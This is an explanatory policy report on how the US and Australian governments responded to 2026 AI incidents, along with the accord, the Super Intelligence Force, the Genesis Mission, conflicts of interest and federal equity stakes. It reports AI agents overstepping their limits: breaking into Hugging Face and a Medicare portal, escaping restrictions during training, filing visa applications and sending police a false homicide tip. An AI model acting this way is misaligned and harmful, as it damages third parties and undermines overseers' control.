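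The government had meanwhile ordered a rapid review of the incident, and on 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* describes plans for compulsory incident reports and a regulator that can test models and impose significant penalties. The government also proposes to make it a crime for a company to develop a harmful model and fail to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said nobody should be able to argue they "did not know the computer was loaded".

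The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027, which is too late to affect this case. The Australian Federal Police did not open an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics adds that OpenAI is unlikely to face consequences and that the agent broke no current law. No court has ruled on whether the agent broke the law, and one is unlikely to do so without a police investigation.

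The Australian plan would give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties, though critics may find this lenient. The portal's operators failed to notice the intrusion for 83 days, until OpenAI told them. If reporting always led to the maximum penalty, a company in OpenAI's position might keep quiet. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian committee that they would welcome a legal duty to report, and acknowledged that reporting was voluntary for now.

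### Who investigated, and with what powers

The two intrusions, and others by Anthropic's models, led to several inquiries on two continents.

| Inquiry | Power over the company | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood reports on Hugging Face | None | Published on 26 August |
| Senator Josh Hawley's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach | Depends on a committee's power to subpoena | No findings apparently published |
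| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Can subpoena documents and testimony, and sue | Subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic; no known outcome |
| Australian parliamentary committee | Can question witnesses and recommend laws | An apology and support for a reporting duty |
| Australian rapid review | Can recommend laws | Government accepted all 18 recommendations |

Hawley opened his inquiry in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, has the strongest powers of the five. Walker's *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (2026) reported that by 30 September the agency was investigating both companies, amid scrutiny of recently revealed security incidents.

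In mid-October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic each a demand of more than 50 pages. The demands cover records on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The agency also plans to make senior executives testify. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the FTC will send demands to other AI companies later.

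The FTC can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices, and it has acted before against firms that failed to take reasonable care of consumers' data. That authority only partly fits the intrusions, because Hugging Face and Services Australia were not OpenAI's customers in the matter and had not relied on an advertisement. The FTC would have a more conventional case if it found that a company had told customers its models were safer than its own records showed. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested going further and making developers liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests end up hacking someone.

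OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own work before any official sanction. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

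On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got past its restrictions during training. OpenAI announced a broader pause, covering training, testing and other use of its most capable models with tools. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope during internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

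These decisions probably cost the companies more than anything a government had done about the intrusions. They are evidence that a developer will sometimes give up revenue for safety, but weaker evidence of accountability in Bovens's sense, because the same managers decided when to stop and what counted as safe enough to restart.

### Four layers of control

On 29 September, President Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

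The accord describes four layers of control for companies that train or deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, both in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and are meant to keep models from hacking or otherwise gaining unintended access to systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes what doesn't.
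3. An independent outside auditor assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and sees that the company fixes the problems they find.

The four layers resemble financial auditing, and the first directly addresses what went wrong that summer, but none of them involves telling the victim. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's security team found the intrusion by reviewing old runs, which is roughly what the second layer calls for, yet Services Australia still waited about a month for an email. An auditor or a board committee might have asked why nobody had told the agency, but the accord would not have required OpenAI to do so.

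The wording is also weak. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers. They use "will" only at the end, where they promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They add that it may make sense over time to turn the measures into law.

### The foreign-investment test

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can negotiate agreements with companies to reduce national security risks from foreign investment in American businesses. By law, these agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, an article in Homeland Security News Wire by a writer who led a team at CFIUS, applies the same standard to the accord. It finds promising ideas but nothing that compels a company to change its behaviour. The writer notes that any government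 lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement, because nobody can show that a company has broken a promise worded that way.

The four layers could reduce the risk if companies build them well. But many AI developers already have internal safety teams, as Crowell & Moring point out, and OpenAI had a security team when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Under the accord, each company decides how strong to make its controls, at least until the signatories agree on standards.

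An outside auditor can verify a good deal, but only against a standard, and the accord does not contain one. The company also chooses the auditor and presumably pays for it. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but they also have detailed accounting rules and a regulator that can punish them.

The accord gives no official a right to see an audit report, and it contains no penalty. CFIUS can insist on both access to audit reports and penalties because a foreign investor needs clearance for a deal. The accord did not make anything the AI companies needed from the government conditional on their compliance. Proposals for enforceable agreements try to add such a condition.

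The accord also covers only six companies. Microsoft, Amazon and Reflection, which all have agreements to supply AI to the Pentagon's classified networks, did not sign it.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's AI policy. It has four leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who heads it
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief
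- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce

The Force is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, and to report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities. If the 120 days began with Trump's announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. Clayton has called an incident-reporting system a central priority.

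On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public website during testing, one in May and the rest in August. Officials had processed none of them. Another Anthropic model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic had discovered these incidents in late September.

The Force's leaders responded with a statement that notifying the government and repairing the damage was "not optional" for any AI company. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) notes that the statement did not explain how officials would enforce this or what the penalties would be. The statement also did not cite a law that created the duty. About a week later, the Force was still considering mandatory reporting requirements, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task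 Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*. For now, compliance depends on the companies' wish to stay on good terms with the government, though that can be a strong motive for a company that has seen Commerce take a model off the market.

The Force combines intelligence, defence and consumer protection in one body. This is practical because an agent that breaks into a government website may concern all three, and a company that discovers the break-in shouldn't have to guess which agency to call. The Australian email shows what can happen when a company writes to the wrong address.

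But the combination also gives each leader two roles. Clayton wants "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with the companies, while Ferguson, who sits beside him, has subpoenaed two of them. A company's lawyers may advise it to be less candid in front of the chairman of the agency investigating it. Michael, who negotiates the Pentagon's AI contracts and wrote the memorandum calling Anthropic a supply chain risk, now helps decide whether Anthropic has dealt properly with its incidents. The Pentagon also depends on several of the other signatories, so it has reasons to be lenient with them. And because an intelligence chief heads the body, the public may find it harder to learn what companies have reported, especially if officials classify the details.

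The Force has shown no power to fine or sue anyone. Kupor plans to work through agencies that can, including the FTC, the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and to audit how companies carry out the accord. The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the 'Super Intelligence' task force will push AI* also reports doubts from legal experts, who say lawmakers did not write the product liability and anti-hacking laws with AI models in mind. Hacking laws, for instance, usually depend on what a person intended, and OpenAI has described the Medicare intrusion as unintentional.

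The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. Its founding memorandum, as summarised in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, is mainly about foreign states, criminal organisations and people or companies who misuse AI. A developer whose agents break the law by accident fits that description poorly. Federal prosecutors must also notify the task force, if it asks, before they open an AI investigation or bring charges. This could keep two offices from pursuing the same case, but it gives senior officials in Washington an early chance to discourage a case.

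Congress may become more active. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the new Democratic majorities elected in November, which will have subpoena power, will investigate AI companies.

### The dates set in December

On 3 December the Force's leaders met the signatories, with SpaceX now representing xAI, and agreed on the first deadlines. CNA quotes the White House's account of the deadlines.

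| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to have" an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

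These deadlines are an improvement on "believe" and "should", because an outsider can at least check whether a company has named an auditor by New Year. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, still describes the accord as nonbinding.

Oddly, each company is to hire its auditor a month before it has the minimum standards that the auditor would presumably check. The auditor could use that month to learn how the company works or to help it write better standards, but if it helped with the standards, it would later be judging its own advice. The published dates also don't include one for completing or releasing an audit, so a company could meet all four deadlines without the public learning whether its controls would have stopped the July attack.

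### Should the companies police themselves?

Trump said the accord had "a tremendous self-policing aspect" and called it "morally binding". Clayton and Kupor make a more detailed case. Clayton wants the government to be informed at each step without "holding people back". He also insists that developers are responsible for what their products do: "If your product does that, you are responsible." On this view, companies should choose their own precautions and answer under existing law when those precautions fail. Kupor adds that the United States can keep its lead in AI and still develop it responsibly.

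The Medicare case offers this view some support. OpenAI found the intrusion by searching its own records, and a government inspector would have struggled to find one run among billions. Frontier models also change within months, so a detailed statute written in July might already have had gaps by October. Australia's bill will reach Parliament at least half a year after the intrusion that prompted it.

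In reply, one critic, a contributor to Homeland Security News Wire, argues that nothing in the accord changes the companies' commercial reasons to keep testing frontier capabilities. A company that slows down alone loses ground to one that doesn't, even if both would prefer a slower pace. Existing law is a good backstop only if someone is willing and able to bring a case, and in the Medicare case nobody even reported a crime to the police.

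Clayton's principle is less convincing because no developer was publicly known to have been penalized for any of the intrusions by early December. The FTC may change that. The December promises could help it, since a company that publicly commits to hiring an auditor and doesn't may have deceived its customers. Such a case would be much harder to build on a statement of what the company believes it should do.

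The accord is voluntary, and the law firm Crowell & Moring warns that regular meetings among competitors to set standards could raise antitrust concerns. Private plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. A law requiring the same controls would reduce that risk, because each company would be obeying the statute instead of an agreement with its rivals. Several states have begun to pass such laws, including requirements to report critical incidents and, in Illinois, to undergo safety audits. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the accord's ideas.

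## Shared laboratories and shared staff: the Genesis Mission and Detachment 201

The White House accord concerns what AI companies do on their own premises. The companies' engineers also work alongside government scientists in the Energy Department's national laboratories, which use the companies' models. Technology executives have also taken part-time government posts.

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 to apply AI to scientific research, mainly through the Department of Energy's 17 laboratories. Universities and companies run nearly all of these under contract. The department aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade (Department of Energy, 2025). Scientific productivity has no agreed measure, so it will be hard to tell whether the mission has succeeded.

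### What each side brings

The executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) requires the Secretary of Energy to build an American Science and Security Platform that combines supercomputers, cloud computing, scientific datasets, AI models trained for particular sciences, and robotic laboratories. An AI agent could then propose an experiment, a robotic laboratory could run it, and the result could go back to the model. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, calls this a "closed-loop system" in *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* (American Nuclear Society, 2025).

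The laboratories' most unusual contribution is decades of experimental data, but CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* notes that much of it is raw or unstructured, so someone has to clean it before a model can learn from it. Congress gave the department $150 million through 2026 for the laboratories to build AI models with industry, a small sum compared with what frontier developers spend.

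The department also has land and power connections. In July 2025 it chose four of its sites for private AI data centres, including Savannah River, where DuPont built reactors in the 1950s. That October it announced new supercomputers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, with the chipmaker AMD. The companies would pay for the machines, the department would house them, and both would use them.

On 18 December 2025 the department named 24 organisations as partners in the mission, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Some had signed memoranda of understanding, which normally record intentions without obliging anyone to spend money. Anthropic was similarly tentative, announcing that it "seeks to provide" researchers with Claude and a team of engineers, who could build agents for the department's main problems and connect Claude to scientific instruments.

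Much of the more concrete work predates the mission. According to Anthropic, Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, extended access to Claude to about 10,000 staff in July 2025, for work that includes nuclear deterrence research. Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico, arranged to install OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer, according to insideHPC's *Los Alamos and OpenAI Partner on National Security* (2025). The Decoder adds that OpenAI researchers with security clearances were to advise on nuclear-related projects there.

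In return, the companies get experience as well as publicity. Anthropic expects to use what it learns from the department's scientists to improve its own tools. Few commercial customers could offer it comparable experience in fields such as fusion research or weapons physics.

### Who owns the results, and what has arrived

The order did not settle who owns the results. It instructed the Secretary to write policies on ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercial use, including for discoveries from "AI-directed experiments". One contract form it suggests is the cooperative research and development agreement, which laboratories have used since the 1980s. Under such an agreement, the company can usually get an option on an exclusive licence to the laboratory's inventions in an agreed field, while the government keeps the right to use them.

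AI makes that arrangement harder to apply. A federal appeals court held in 2022 that only a human can be an inventor under US patent law, so if an AI agent does nearly all the work, there may be no patent to divide. If a company trains its model further on laboratory data, the improvement is stored in the model's weights, and nobody can separate the government's contribution from the company's. An agreement would have to settle in advance whether the company may sell the improved model to others.

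The order also gave the Secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, and the department published 26 in February 2026. He had 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to "seek to demonstrate" a first working version of the platform on at least one of them. It isn't clear from the public record whether he did.

The clearest thing delivered is a classified cloud for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA (2026) announced it with Amazon Web Services on 30 June. The cloud can hold Secret/Restricted Data, a category that covers weapon design, and will support NNSA's work for the Genesis Mission. According to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*, it is the agency's first cloud with enterprise authorisation for such data. The cloud is useful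 infrastructure, but it provides little evidence about whether AI is speeding up science.

The Secretary must report every year to the President, through his science adviser and the budget office, on the platform, its scientific results and its partnerships with companies. The first report was due on 24 November 2026. The order doesn't require anyone to publish the reports or send them to Congress. The department's inspector general and the congressional auditor can examine the laboratories, but their access to a partner company's work will depend on its partnership agreement.

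### The classifier for nuclear-weapons questions

In one small joint project, for example, Anthropic and NNSA built a classifier meant to distinguish someone designing a nuclear weapon from someone asking about reactors, medicine or arms control.

Anthropic could not do this properly alone because the government classifies much of the information that makes a question dangerous. A company that doesn't know which details matter must either block the whole subject, which would frustrate engineering students, or guess. NNSA knew the details, but it had no access to Claude's users or to the systems that monitor them, and Anthropic did not want to hand over private conversations. The two sides worked around both kinds of secrecy in stages:

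1. From April 2024, NNSA specialists tried to get dangerous information out of Claude in a top secret environment. Anthropic believed that no frontier model had been used in one before, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).
2. After about a year, NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic.
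3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
4. Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA and generated more than 300 artificial ones, some dangerous and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the number.
5. NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, Anthropic adjusted it, and they repeated the process.

Anthropic reports that in that test the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the dangerous prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. If these figures are right, about 73 percent of the test prompts were dangerous, whereas almost none are in real use.

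This leaves only about 80 harmless prompts in a test of 300. Even if a classifier got all 80 right, its actual false-alarm rate could, by the usual statistical standard, be as high as 3.7 percent. If the rate were only 0.1 percent and one conversation in 100,000 were dangerous, the classifier would raise about 100 false alarms per 100,000 conversations and catch at most one real case.

Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on a share of real conversations. News from the Middle East had prompted many people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of their conversations. A second tool, which summarises flagged conversations together, identified these as discussions of current events. Anthropic's example of a successful catch involves its own testers, who were sending Claude alarming prompts without knowing the classifier was on. Anthropic gave no count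 of real users caught, so the published evidence shows that the filter is promising but gives little indication of how many dangerous people it stops.

Heidy Khlaaf, who also criticised the Pentagon's reliance on companies' risk forecasts, calls the project "security theater". According to the AI Now Institute's summary, she argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier has nothing to protect if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. This is a good reason to doubt that Claude could recite a weapon design, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could combine scattered public facts or help with the engineering. The public can't judge how serious that risk is because NNSA's test results are secret.

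The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) gives a different reason for modest expectations. The forum, an industry body for frontier developers, held workshops in 2025 with nuclear experts, who thought an attacker's main obstacle was getting nuclear material rather than knowledge. Guarding the facilities that hold the material may therefore do more good than filtering a model's answers.

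Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar filters with NNSA. The forum's paper links to Anthropic's work and mentions classifiers as one possible safeguard, but doesn't report that any other company has adopted Anthropic's. The forum releases material on the subject only after experts have reviewed it, according to its *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, so companies may have exchanged more than they have published.

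### Whether the nuclear work survived

Trump's order of 27 February 2026 against Anthropic applied to the Energy Department as well as the Pentagon. A week later, an NNSA spokesperson said the department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The department does not seem to have announced the result.

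Neither the government-wide ban nor the designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld stops NNSA from working with Anthropic. Judge Lin's rulings have blocked the ban since March, and the designation covers only Pentagon work. No court has ordered the Energy Department to continue the partnership.

Anthropic could keep using the classifier even if every agency cancelled its Claude subscription, because it runs on Anthropic's systems and monitors Anthropic's customers. But if NNSA stopped testing new models or revising its list of warning signs, Anthropic would find it harder to keep the classifier up to date, since it is based on what officials knew in 2025. The Department of Energy's *AI* page describes NNSA as the lead agency for testing frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk, so Anthropic has no obvious substitute.

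### Executives in uniform

On 13 June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, a rank that career officers usually reach after more than 15 years:

- Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the military
- Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta
- Kevin Weil, then chief product officer of OpenAI
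- Bob McGrew, an adviser to the AI company Thinking Machines Lab and formerly OpenAI's head of research

Detachment 201 is named after the code a web server returns when it has created something new. The Army expected each member to serve about 120 hours a year while keeping a civilian job. Members were to advise on how to train soldiers to use AI, how to buy commercial technology and how to recruit specialists.

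The Army said the four would not work on projects involving their employers, pass information to them or take part in projects that could benefit them financially. It does not seem to have published recusal agreements that would show what these limits cover.

OpenAI's prototype agreement with the Pentagon started three days after the ceremony. In August 2025 the Army gave Palantir an agreement worth up to $10 billion that merged dozens of existing contracts. There is no public evidence that Weil or Sankar had any part in these awards, and the companies must have begun negotiating long before. General advice is the harder problem, because an officer who persuades the Army to buy more commercial software helps Palantir without discussing a Palantir contract.

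### Part-time advisers and the Tech Force

A special government employee is someone an agency expects to work no more than 130 days in any 365-day period, with or without pay. Congress created the status in 1962 so that outside experts could advise the government without giving up their careers. Elon Musk held that status in early 2025, while he owned xAI.

The venture capitalist David Sacks worked part-time for the government as Trump's special adviser on AI and crypto. The Genesis order requires the Energy Secretary to coordinate with the holder of that post when setting up partnerships with outside companies. This gave an investor an official role in a programme that brings AI companies into the national laboratories. The White House gave Sacks written waivers for his remaining interests in both industries. Critics objected that he still had stakes in many technology companies through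 his firm, and he replied that he had sold large holdings and followed the ethics rules.

The Office of Personnel Management announced the Tech Force in December 2025 as a plan to bring about 1,000 technologists into federal agencies, usually for two years. Most were to be early in their careers, with some experienced managers on leave from partner companies. The partners, which include OpenAI, Google and Palantir, agreed to consider participants for jobs afterwards.

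### What the conflict rules cover

The main law, section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, makes it a crime for an official to take a substantial personal part in a "particular matter" that affects their own finances, or those of a spouse, an employer or a company that has promised them a job. Contracts and rules aimed at one industry count as particular matters, but broad policies that affect many different interests do not.

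| Person | Time in government | Can a company keep paying them? | Does section 208 apply? | Financial disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special government employee | Expected to be 130 days a year or fewer | Yes | Yes | Often confidential |
| Reserve lieutenant colonel | Part-time | Yes, for the civilian job | Yes, while serving | Confidential, if required |
| Tech Force member | Usually two years, full-time | Not for the government work | Yes | Usually confidential, if required |
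| Company engineer posted to an agency | Set by the agreement | Yes, the company is the employer | No | Normally none |

The last row has the widest gap. OpenAI's engineers at military commands may influence how officers use its models, but section 208 doesn't cover them because they are not officials. Federal procurement rules address some conflicts of interest among contractors' staff, but don't automatically apply to the Pentagon's prototype agreements. Congress did extend one safeguard to these agreements, the law against leaking rivals' bids and the government's evaluations of them.

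Waivers weaken the statute for rich advisers. An agency can excuse an official whose financial interest is probably too small to affect their work, and the ethics rules allow it to compare that interest with the person's total wealth. A million-dollar stake might therefore disqualify an engineer but not a billionaire. The 130-day limit also depends on a good-faith estimate made at the start, so an adviser who unexpectedly works longer keeps the status for the rest of that year.

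For the Tech Force, the difficulty is mostly about future jobs. A manager on leave from Google who has been promised a job on return must stay out of matters that affect Google's finances. A 25-year-old who hopes to work there in two years has no such promise, so the statute doesn't apply until they start discussing a job with the company. They might still avoid annoying a likely employer, and no disclosure form would reveal that.

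People also move from government to companies. Anthropic has an advisory council that includes former senators and former leaders from the Defense, Energy and Justice departments and the intelligence agencies. The law restricts former officials from lobbying their old colleagues on matters they handled, permanently in some cases, but mostly leaves them free to advise a company behind the scenes on what the government wants.

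### Expertise and dependence

Supporters of these exchanges argue that the government cannot hire enough people who understand frontier AI. Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, said at an Amazon Web Services event in June 2026 that his agency had been a leading customer for high-performance computing for 30 years but that industry now invests far more. "The U.S. government can no longer set the pace," he said. His audience had an interest in agreeing, but the gap in spending is real.

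Part-time service also attracts people who would refuse a government salary. A chief technology officer may agree to serve in the Army for three weeks a year but not full-time for three years. An officer on duty is also subject to military law, so the Army has more power to discipline a reservist who misuses information than an unpaid adviser who does the same.

Companies also need the government's help, as the nuclear classifier showed. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields, recommends that the government share classified threat intelligence with AI developers and that the two sides develop staff vetting suited to sensitive AI work. Several of its authors work for companies that could profit from these recommendations, as the paper discloses. But developers do need the intelligence,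 because they can't defend themselves against foreign spies they aren't cleared to hear about.

The first objection to these advisers is that their expertise comes with a point of view. A Palantir executive understands software but has also spent years believing that the military should buy more of it. That belief may be sincere and even correct, but recusing the executive from Palantir's contracts does nothing to balance it.

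Exchanges can also leave the government as dependent as before. A reservist who serves 120 hours a year can't run a testing programme, and a Tech Force engineer may leave just as they have learned how an agency works. The UK AI Security Institute built its own technical staff instead. Temporary experts would be much more useful to a US agency with enough permanent staff to question their advice and continue the work after they leave.

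## Government shares in chip and AI companies

Since the summer of 2025, the US government has been acquiring shares in companies it buys from or regulates, mainly in chips, critical minerals and nuclear energy. The conflict-of-interest rules for part-time advisers deal with such shares when individual officials own them. The government also charges a duty on some AI chips on their way to China. It is not publicly known to own part of any frontier AI developer, though President Trump and OpenAI have both discussed the idea.

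### Four ways to hold part of a company

| Instrument | What the state gets | Control it brings | US example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares | Part of the profits and of any rise in value | Votes, unless the contract limits them | Intel, about 10 percent |
| Warrant | A right to buy shares later at a fixed price | None until the state uses it | Lithium Americas, 5 percent, in return for deferred loan payments |
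| Golden share | Often no money | A veto over certain decisions | US Steel |
| Cut of revenue | Money from each sale | None inside the company | Duty on AI chips for China |

A cut of revenue isn't ownership, but it too makes the government's income depend on a company's sales.

Deals often combine these instruments. The Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, which makes rare-earth magnets, and received a ten-year warrant. Converting the stock and exercising the warrant would give the department about 15 percent of the company, according to Yeni Safak's *Trump seriously considering US stake in Nvidia, report says*. The government has considerable control over US Steel's business decisions but, as the Cato Institute points out, no direct financial stake.

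### How Intel's grants became shares

Intel designs processors and runs its own factories. In November 2024 it signed an agreement with the Commerce Department for grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking. The government had not yet paid most of that money in August 2025, when Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his past ties to China. Days later Trump announced that the government was taking a stake of about a tenth of the company.

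Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors about the agreement of 22 August, gives the terms:

- Commerce would pay the remaining $5.7 billion in grants early.
- The government would pay another $3.2 billion under the conditions of Secure Enclave, a programme for making secure chips for defence.
- Intel would issue 433.3 million new shares to Commerce, at an average price of $20.47.
- Commerce would also get a five-year warrant for another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, which it could use only if Intel gave up majority ownership of its chipmaking business.

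Intel's shares closed at $24.80 that day, according to CRN's *Intel’s US Equity Deal*, so the government got its stake for about $1.9 billion less than its market value. The government had already awarded Intel the money that officials call an investment. The deal added a requirement that Intel give shares in return.

The shares for Secure Enclave are held in escrow until the government pays for them. If the government never pays some of the money, for whatever reason, the Commerce Department still gets half of the remaining shares for free.

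The government gave up some rights in return for its shares. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) on the closing of the deal shows that Commerce dropped the construction milestones, its claim on part of each project's cash flow above a threshold, and workforce rules that went beyond existing law. Intel still may not spend the money on dividends or share buybacks, and limits on expanding in certain foreign countries remain. The shares look weaker than the grant as a way of getting factories built, because officials could have withheld a grant payment from a factory that was running late, a power that owning a tenth of the company doesn't give them.

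Intel's filing described the government's stake as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. The Commerce Department must vote with Intel's board, with a few exceptions. The broadest exception covers any vote that would materially harm Intel's relationship with the US government, which would probably include a vote on a shareholder proposal to stop selling to the military. On most other matters, the board can count on the government's almost 10 percent of the votes, which makes it harder for private shareholders to replace directors, as Intel warned them.

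The warrant is designed to keep Intel in manufacturing, and it has become a much stronger deterrent since the deal. On the day of the deal, the government's right to buy shares at $20 would have been worth about $1.2 billion if Intel had triggered it. By April 2026 the government's stake was worth $36 billion, according to a Bloomberg figure in The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* (2026). That implies a share price of about $83. At that price, triggering the warrant would cost the other shareholders roughly $15 billion.

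In Intel's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the deal's purpose was American dominance in AI and stronger national security. According to the contract's opening clauses, Intel had requested the payments, but papers prepared for its board and disclosed through a shareholder lawsuit suggest that it had little choice. According to the papers, quoted by Primack (2026) in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, a Commerce lawyer warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". They also record advice that "rejection will have consequences". This is Intel's side of the conversation, and the full meeting notes are still sealed at Intel's request, but managers had no obvious reason to invent a threat in papers for their own directors.

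### The government's cut of chip sales to China

In August 2025 Trump offered to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H20 chip to China if the government got 15 percent of the revenue. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said officials had expressed an "expectation" of the money but had published no regulation requiring it (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia warned investors that such a demand could lead to litigation. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which gave the government a reason to look for another legal form for the payment.

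In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200, and AMD a comparable chip, for a 25 percent fee. JD Supra (2026) connects that announcement to two measures the government took in January 2026:

1. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse a licence for these chips, and put case-by-case review in its place. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that the old presumption still applies to shipments from other countries.
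2. A presidential proclamation put a 25 percent duty on imports of certain advanced chips. The Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) lists exemptions for American data centres, research, startups, public agencies and several other uses. It also rules out drawback, a refund that importers can often claim when they send goods abroad again.

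Manufacturers in Asia make Nvidia's chips, but the US government's licensing rule requires chips for Chinese customers to enter the United States for testing. They incur the duty on entry and are then exported, so the government gets a share of an export sale by taxing an import. The exemptions spare most other buyers. The proclamation's stated reason for the duty is that such imports threaten national security when they don't help build up the American supply chain. That reason fits poorly with chips that enter the country because the government requires them to be tested there.

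The scheme has probably raised little money. In July 2026 the Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had reached China (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If the duty had applied to the full price of every chip, it would have raised $600 million.

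On 17 November Kress announced that Nvidia had stopped these shipments. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Beijing had also been restricting imports. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland.

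### Counting the stakes

In early December 2026, CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* used a count by the Cato Institute, which opposes such stakes. Cato's running tally stood at 31 deals in the middle of the year, according to its *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* (2026). The list includes US Steel, where the government has a golden share, and companies where it has only warrants, so the government owns ordinary shares in fewer than 41 companies. The count can also rise by several companies at once. In May 2026, the Commerce Department agreed to give $2 billion in grants to nine quantum-computing companies, including IBM, in exchange for shares.

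Estimates of the money vary more. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, from February 2026, counted $10 billion in federal funds committed in exchange for equity, nearly nine tenths of it for Intel. The Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, gives $26.7 billion across 30 deals. It uses public sources and counts everything announced since January 2025, including arrangements that only resemble shareholding. The later date and wider definition probably explain much of the difference.

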